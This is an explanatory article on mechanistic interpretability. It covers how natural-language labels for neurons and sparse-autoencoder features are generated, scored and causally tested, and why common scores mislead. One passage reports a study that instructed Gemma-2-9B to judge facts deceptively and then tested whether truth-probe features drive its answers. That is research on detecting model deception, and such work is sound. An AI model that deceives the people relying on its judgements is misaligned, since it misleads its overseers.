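# Whether natural-language descriptions of neural networks can be linked to their internal mechanisms

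## What does it take for a description to be about a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Engineers design the training process without choosing what the network learns. Training sets billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as they would a computer program, so researchers have to reconstruct the network's procedure after training.

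Much of what interpretability researchers produce is now plain English. A researcher, or more often another language model, attaches a phrase such as "legal contracts" to one part of a network, writes a paragraph on how the network solved a problem, or turns a snapshot of its internal state into a few sentences. Any such statement is a *description*, and a short one attached to a single part is a *label*. The network under study is the *target model*. Its *mechanism* is the internal states, and the causal steps between them, by which it turns an input into an output. Showing that a description is true of the mechanism is harder than producing a fluent one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into taking the network apart, describing the parts and testing the descriptions, and they acknowledge that researchers in the field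 have often treated an untested description as a finding.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using a stack of *layers*. At each layer, the model has an *activation* for each token in the sequence, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers.

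In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running list per position, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at a position. Because layers only add to the activation, its value at any depth is the input's starting representation plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this lets researchers attribute part of an output to a particular component.

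The MLP contains *neurons*, each of which outputs a single number. Many neurons can respond strongly to several unrelated subjects, although early researchers hoped that each would stand for one thing. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more items of meaning than it has numbers in its list. It gives each item its own direction, a pattern of proportions across the whole list, at nearly right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues still count this as a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a network has enough room to store every item separately. A *feature* is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and its strength varies from one activation to another.

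To find features, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few entries. It does not reward entries that humans can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so researchers have to name the entries afterwards. The rebuilding also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

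### One label, four claims

Take an invented case. A language model contains a feature that is silent on ordinary words, active on years such as 1932, and stronger the later the year. A researcher labels it "years". The same model can also do a small task: given "The exhibition opened in 1932 and closed in 19", it continues with two digits above 32. The researcher who writes "years" might mean any of these:

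- *Behaviour.* Given an opening year, the model writes a later closing year.
- *Information.* The feature's strength shows whether the model is reading a year, and roughly which one.
- *Cause.* Changing the feature's strength changes which years the model writes.
- *Steps.* The model stores the opening year in this feature, a later layer reads it there and makes the larger numbers more probable, and the answer comes from that.

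Only the claim about steps describes a mechanism in the full sense. Each of the four needs its own evidence.

A description of a model's behaviour can be tested without looking inside the model. One can run the model on a few hundred prompts with different years and wordings and count the sensible answers. Even a perfect score would not show which procedure the model uses, because the model might compare two numbers or might have memorised which closing years tend to follow which opening years. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. An explanation can be faithful in the first sense but not the second. For example, Sharkey and colleagues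 recall a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Someone who had seen only its correct sums would probably have described ordinary addition.

To test the information claim, the researcher collects passages with and without years and checks whether the feature's strength separates them. When the property could be anywhere in an activation, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activation. The choice of passages matters a good deal because "years" and "four-digit numbers" will score the same if the passages contain no four-digit prices or postcodes. Sharkey and colleagues report that in an experiment on BERT, an early Google language model, annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example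 sentences came from.

### Encoded and used

A successful probe shows that the model *encodes* a property, in the sense that an outside observer can extract it, but not that the model *uses* the property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that being extractable is necessary for use but not sufficient.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read from its activations. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from what remained. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged,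 at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. A probe identified fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not track how much word prediction depended on the property. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment would not detect because it deleted them only from the final activations.

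A newer experiment found a similar gap at the level of features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively. They broke a probe for truth into SAE features and removed these in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features prominent only in the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they selected the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%. A probe's weights are therefore a weak guide to what the model uses, though better than chance.

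### Changing the inside of a network

Evidence about causes requires an *intervention*: the researcher changes an internal state, lets the rest of the network run on, and observes the output.

The bluntest kind of intervention is *ablation*, which removes something from the network. We can set the "years" feature to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check which closing years the model then writes. If they no longer come after the opening year, the feature was necessary on those prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider using the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

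In *steering*, researchers instead hold a feature at a high value while the model writes, then read the result. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based on inputs alone would have missed the connection to war. Similarly, "years" might perfectly summarize what activates a feature without revealing that it promotes the vocabulary of museum notices. Researchers must also choose the strength carefully, because amplifying a feature too much ruins the text.

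*Activation patching* replaces a state with one from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, sets out a version with three runs:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

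In a patching experiment, a model might be run on two English sentences about where a landmark stands, with an internal state from the run that answers "Paris" replacing the corresponding state in the other run. If the second answer moves towards "Paris", the replacement was enough to cause that change. The experiment tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both call for a place name, so patching between them will not locate the parts of the model that work out that a place name should follow.

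The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that pasting a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting from a failing run into a working one tests whether it is necessary, and the answers can differ. If either of two components could do the job alone, ablating one changes nothing, so it appears to do nothing. Real networks contain such backups, which in one study compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a small change after ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

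An *interchange intervention* is the same operation, replacing an internal state with the value it takes on a different input, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the terms as synonyms. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it formally and uses it for a more demanding purpose, testing a stated algorithm. The researcher says in advance which variable of the algorithm a state holds, and therefore what each swap should produce. In the invented case, the researcher runs the exhibition prompt with 1971 as the opening year, saves the strength of the "years" feature, and substitutes it into the run with 1932. If the feature holds the opening year, the model should now continue with digits above 71, although its prompt still reads 1932. An answer of 45 counts against the claim. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the share of swaps that produce the predicted result the interchange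 intervention accuracy.

Even a perfect score on this swap would not establish the claim about steps. The feature might push the output towards larger digits without any comparison taking place, which would produce much the same result. To rule that out, the researcher has to find and swap the state that holds the outcome of the comparison, then do the same for each remaining step. Matching a whole algorithm is therefore much more work than testing one feature.

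*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines what claims each kind of evidence supports, using a chatbot's refusals as an example. If certain activations correlate with refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations causes refusals, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. The usual evidence for a feature's label is that the label predicts when the feature will be active on unseen text. Joshi and colleagues classify this evidence as correlational, although readers tend to think the label states what the feature represents in the model.

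### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set the terms that most later work uses. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

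A description can be useful without being about the mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. Human judges also cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could recognise the true account would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

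They also reject a strict yes-or-no answer. Every explanation simplifies, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails. It is more sensible to ask how faithful the explanation is, for which tasks and over which range of inputs. "Stores the opening year" might hold for twentieth-century exhibitions but fail for medieval battles. That seems right, so a description should state the range of inputs over which somebody has tested it.

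### Two obstacles

English words may not correspond to the states and steps inside a network, which is one possible obstacle to linking descriptions to mechanisms. A feature might respond to a mix of years, page numbers and certain prices that no phrase captures, or a computation might be spread over so many layers that there is no separate step to name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. For such concepts, a short accurate sentence may not exist, in which case no amount of training would enable a system to write one.

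There is also no *ground truth* for rewarding good descriptions or penalizing bad ones. People can tell the developer of an image classifier which photographs contain cats, but nobody can say in the same way which description of a feature in a large model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg said in 2020 that this kind of supervision cannot be obtained, and Joshi and colleagues still write that interpretability "lacks true concept labels". Sharkey and colleagues list exceptions, but most are small networks whose weights researchers set by hand or compiled from a known program, and it is uncertain how far lessons from these apply to large models.

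Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose the "years" feature stores the opening year. Then a simple, true sentence about it exists, but a system rewarded in training for convincing prose may write "historical events" instead, and no one has the correct answer needed to correct it. Now suppose a developer rewards a describing system whenever a second model can rebuild the activation from its text. The developer can then score a description of any activation without human answers. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify a state without explaining what the state does. "A museum notice mentioning 1932" might be enough to rebuild the activation but would leave out the comparison of years.

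Interventions partly make up for the lack of known correct descriptions. If a description predicts the result of an intervention, the experiment can show that the description is wrong even if nobody knows the right one. Testing each claim takes many runs of the model, and the description must be definite enough to predict something. Interventions also don't show why a describing system makes errors. It may keep writing fluent falsehoods because no true sentence was available or because nothing in its training favoured the true one, and the output looks the same in both cases. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, so that they can supply correct descriptions in training and see whether the errors go away.

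## How are descriptions of neurons and features written and scored?

Since nobody has the correct labels for a large model's neurons, researchers usually grade a label by how well it predicts. Someone who knows only the label "years" should be able to predict where the neuron or feature will be active in text they have not seen. Accurate predictions support a claim about what information the neuron or feature carries, but they are only weak evidence about its causal role in the model.

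### From fixed lists to free text

Automatic labelling started with image classifiers. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) labelled each neuron with a concept from a fixed list. It used images in which every pixel already carried concept labels, and chose the concept whose pixels best matched those on which the neuron was active. It measured the match by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

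Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate why the choice of measure matters with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the three pets. *Recall* is the share of the neuron's active images that show the labelled concept. *Precision* is the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is active.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
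|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision alone cannot tell "pet" from "cat". IoU picks out the right label.

Methods that choose descriptions from a fixed list of concepts can't produce one that isn't on the list. MILAN, a system that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, instead wrote free text, using a model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. Language models posed a further problem of scale, because they have hundreds of thousands of neurons and no equivalent of labelled pixels.

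### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 both write the labels and grade them. They labelled every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows for each neuron:

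1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record how active the neuron is on every token.
2. Pick the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
3. *Explain.* Show GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and ask for a short description.
4. *Simulate.* Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activity on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
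5. *Score.* Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The score is the Pearson correlation over all the tokens in the scoring excerpts pooled together. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

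A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Stretching or shifting all the simulated values leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator's scale need not match the neuron's.

In an invented five-token excerpt, the real activations are (0, 8, 0, 0, 6), and the simulator uses the label to predict (0, 10, 0, 10, 0). It correctly picks the second token, misses the fifth and wrongly picks the fourth. The averages are 2.8 and 4, the numerator is 24, and the denominator is $\sqrt{60.8}\times\sqrt{120}\approx 85.4$, so $r\approx 0.28$. If the simulator had predicted (0, 10, 0, 0, 10), the score would have been 0.98, even though it predicted the same value for activations of 8 and 6. When a neuron is inactive on most tokens, the score depends mostly on predicting which tokens activate it, and little on predicting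 how strongly.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons from the released data.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 overlooked a simple pattern or that the neuron has none. GPT-4 was responsible for some of the shortfall, since people wrote better explanations and revising an explanation to account for counterexamples raised its score. But OpenAI also suspected that some neurons respond to too many unrelated things for any short description, or to concepts that people have no words for. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a neuron needs a better explainer or a different kind of description.

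People who look only at a neuron's strongest responses can rate a label much more favorably than its score does. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the researchers rated GPT-4's labels for neurons that OpenAI's procedure had scored above 0.35. They gave the labels from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. In a larger sample chosen by the same cutoff, labels from that prompt had an average simulation score of only 0.23, with a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of the gap. The raters also saw the neuron's activations as they judged each label, and a label can seem to fit activations that it is too imprecise to predict.

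Correct answers were available for only a few cases. OpenAI had created "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known meaning, and Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to compare ways of prompting the explainer. Their simpler prompts mostly did better, but with so few puzzles the differences were of borderline statistical significance.

### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE can have millions of features, and simulating each one token by token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the simulation with yes-or-no questions. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, sees 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. A second model, the scorer, then uses the label in one of these tests:

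- *Detection.* The scorer sees whole excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and has to pick those out.
- *Fuzzing.* The excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scorer has to judge whether the marked tokens are ones that the label describes.

By their estimate, scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs about \$590 for detection and \$680 for fuzzing, compared with \$3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Running both tests helps locate mistakes, because a label that names the right words but leaves out the context in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

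Researchers often report the result as *balanced accuracy*:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\,\big(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\big)$$

Positives are the excerpts for which "yes" is correct. In an early version, EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, used 50 activating and 20 non-activating excerpts per feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 71% of these, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language, avoided this imbalance by using 50 excerpts of each kind.

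To check the scores against human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and by this standard they do about as well or better. The human ratings are not ground truth, though, since the raters also judged labels against example texts.

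The label depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the excerpts with the strongest activations, as Bills and colleagues had done, the labels were more concise and specific, but they failed to cover the excerpts on which the feature was weakly active. This failure would not have affected a score computed only on strong activations.

Labels from a stronger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about the same as Llama's and as labels written by a person. This differs from OpenAI's result for neurons, where people did better than GPT-4. The similar scores suggest that the writer's skill was no longer the main limit for SAE features, although the person was not necessarily trying to write labels that would score well.

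### Labels that are too broad

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but a scorer using it would still get a nearly perfect detection score. It would accept all the activating excerpts and reject nearly all the randomly chosen ones, because most of those don't contain "stop". When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from the labels, a significant fraction of the labels led to no sentences that activated the feature. This may be because the labels left out context or because the model was weak at writing the sentences.

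Oikarinen and colleagues based two sanity checks on this weakness. Both start with a neuron and labels that correctly mark the inputs where its concept is present. The *missing labels test* removes half of these labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds labels at random until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 on over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on eight sets of real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ideal neurons.

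Five of 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation over a representative sample, IoU, cosine similarity, and two standard measures for rare categories (the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve). Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of real neurons when labels were missing, but for only 54% when there were extra labels.

This happens because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 excerpts out of 10,000, and a broad label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label still correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive excerpts, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. SAEs are trained so that their features activate rarely, which makes the problem worst for the features that researchers now study most.

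Bills and colleagues chose a formula that passes both tests, but their way of sampling excerpts makes its scores unreliable. To save money, they scored each label on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Under this kind of sampling, the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of these labels, points out that the label "year 2000 and 2001" would probably get a perfect score for a neuron active only on "2000", since five random excerpts are unlikely to mention 2001.

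Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons with known meanings, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect and random guessing getting about 0. Correlation over a representative sample reached 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top-and-random excerpts 0.66. This is good evidence because the correct labels are known, but neurons that stand for a named class are probably easier to describe than those inside a language model.

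A preference for broad labels does more damage once high-scoring labels become training data for models that write labels, as some already have.

### Passing the test without the label

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen looked for such shortcuts in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The main sample had 1,001 scoring runs covering 500 randomly chosen features from an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't, each with some tokens marked.

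The shortcut comes from how the software places the marks. In an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum. A silent excerpt has no active tokens, so the software marks random positions. It sets the number of random marks to the average count of all active tokens in the activating excerpts, including those too weak to be marked, rounded up. Silent excerpts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts.

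Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and the text, and answers "yes" unless an excerpt has the number of marks that the software gives to silent excerpts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. In one run, every silent excerpt had two marks and every activating excerpt had one, so counting marks got all 25 right.

Chen supplied the number used in the rule, which could have given it an unfair advantage. A version without this information, which answers "yes" to any excerpt with fewer marks than the largest count in the run, scored 0.905. Chen then fixed that version before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, the result was too uncertain to show which did better.

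Other test sets also have shortcuts. Neuronpedia's excerpts for this SAE are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones peak on the middle token. A "simulator" that always predicts activity on that token gets a correlation of 0.73. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, and predicting activity throughout those five scores 0.227, above GPT-4's 0.16 on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4's input did not include that order, so it could not have exploited it.

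Neither of the two main scorers appeared to use the shortcut of counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that silent and activating excerpts had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to 0.499, but the score of a Llama model of the kind used in the original runs changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it may rely to some extent on position.

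Chen also built a cleaner simulation test from ordinary web text, using 64-token passages cut at random points so that a token's position could not be used to predict the feature's activation. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label. For an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. These labels therefore contain information that a scorer can use to predict when their features are active.

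Chen does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored excerpts and the clean passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A test planned in advance gave no evidence that the shortcut had reordered them, though it is unknown how well that test would detect a real reordering. A fair reading is that a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little unless it is reported with the score that a rule ignoring the label would get on the same items, and the score that the same scorer gets with the wrong label.

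### Scores that change with the set-up

A shortcut present in every run inflates scores without making them vary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how scores vary. They scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating excerpts, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. They also compared three SAE designs, since researchers often use these scores to decide which design is more interpretable.

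Together, the procedural choices affected the scores more than the SAE design did, on every measure and in both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

Average scores can be stable while the scores of individual features vary widely. Across four collections of text, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when the researchers redrew the excerpts, stable differences between features explained only 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. For simulation, detection and purity (a measure of whether a feature's strong activations belong only to the labelled concept), the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A high label score is therefore an unreliable reason to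 choose a feature for study unless repeat tests on new excerpts confirm it.

Detection was the most stable of the four measures overall. Fuzzing was the least reliable, and its scores shifted even when a paraphrase kept the label's meaning. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human judgments, with a correlation of 0.69, because such an unstable score is unlikely to correlate that strongly with anything. The difference probably lies in the models, the features or the details of the test.

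Some changes between texts are legitimate, such as a feature for programming terms behaving differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the instability also appeared between two general collections of web text, which specialisation does not explain well.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose comparing several graders and restoring human review. Their system collects labels from three explainer models, scores each label in three ways, and selects features for a person to inspect. The person then decides whether the labels failed because the feature's activating excerpts have no common pattern or because the labels missed one. An ordinary score does not distinguish a missing link between words and internals, as in the first case, from poor use of an available link, as in the second. Kim and colleagues accept that agreement between the explainers is only a proxy for correctness,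 since models can share biases.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how labels score when there is no learned computation to describe. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In some versions they also randomised the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. They trained SAEs on both the random and the trained networks, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and fuzz-test the labels.

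They measured the fuzzing results by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correctly marked example above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers. A control that fed the trained network new random noise for every occurrence of a token scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Earlier work by another group had also found a clear gap in one-layer transformers.

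The labels for the random networks may still be true. Even in a random network, the word "stop" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve the structure of their inputs. An SAE can then find a direction that is active on "stop", and the label "the word *stop*" predicts very well when that direction is active. Their measurements fit this account. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

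So the features of a network that cannot predict text at all can still get a high average score. The score therefore cannot establish that a feature belongs to something the network learned, although the features of trained networks may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network and reporting the difference. They also want measures of how abstract a feature is, because the usual scores can be as high for a feature that recognises one word as for one that recognises an idea.

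### One label for many features

A label may also describe its feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features across both models and four kinds of component.

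McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits of information. If a label $a$ belongs to $n_a$ features, reading it leaves $\log_2 n_a$ bits to settle, so the average amount that labels provide is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

with $N=722$. This comes to 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

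The figure probably overstates the practical problem, because it pools two models and many layers. A researcher normally knows which layer of which model a feature comes from, and "plural nouns, layer 12" is more specific than "plural nouns". Location does not always help, however, because 46 of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once were repeated only within a single layer. The labels also averaged only three words, and some of the experts' notes record distinctions that the labels leave out. For instance, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in scientific writing. The experts could describe these differences, but the labelling task did not require them to do so in the label.

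Detection gives two features the same score if they are active on the same test excerpts and have the same label, whatever else distinguishes them. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that compares a feature with its nearest neighbours, the features most often active on the same texts. The scorer gets pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and has to use the label to tell which is which. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test would take around 32 times as much compute as detection, and McCann has not run it.

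## Do neurons and features cause what their descriptions say?

A high score means that a label predicts when a neuron or feature is active, but it does not show what changing that neuron or feature would do to the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL against both the neurons' activity and their causal effects.

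### The audit of GPT-4's labels

The researchers started with the labels that had the highest OpenAI scores. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence around each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered that text. Any activation above zero counted as active.

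On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the text on which the neurons were active (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the score was 0. The labels were therefore informative, but they often covered text on which the neuron was inactive and missed text on which it was active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on days, "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", but not reliably on other mentions of days. Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny".

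Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with OpenAI's score. This is partly because every label had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens correlations. Counting any activation above zero is also a strict standard for labels that GPT-4 wrote from the strongest activations. Even so, within this top-scoring group, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

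OpenAI's way of sampling text makes such errors easy to miss, as with the neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test examples contain each year, the label's precision is 0.5. But if 0.1% of text excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of OpenAI's five random excerpts does is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.005$$

So about 99.5% of the time, nothing in the sample contradicts the label, and it can get a perfect score.

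For the causal test, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions. In their example, they run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set a "years" neuron to the value it has when the model processes "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, it should output 2001 instead of 2024.

The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense, naming a country's capital and choosing a pronoun to match a name. GPT-2 XL completed all the original prompts correctly. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons in three ways: by the score of a label naming the relevant concept, by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the concept's words, and at random. They then swapped the values of the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

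On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random, though those chosen by number labels did better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept's words did far better than both the labelled and the random neurons, although this method had the advantage of using the words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

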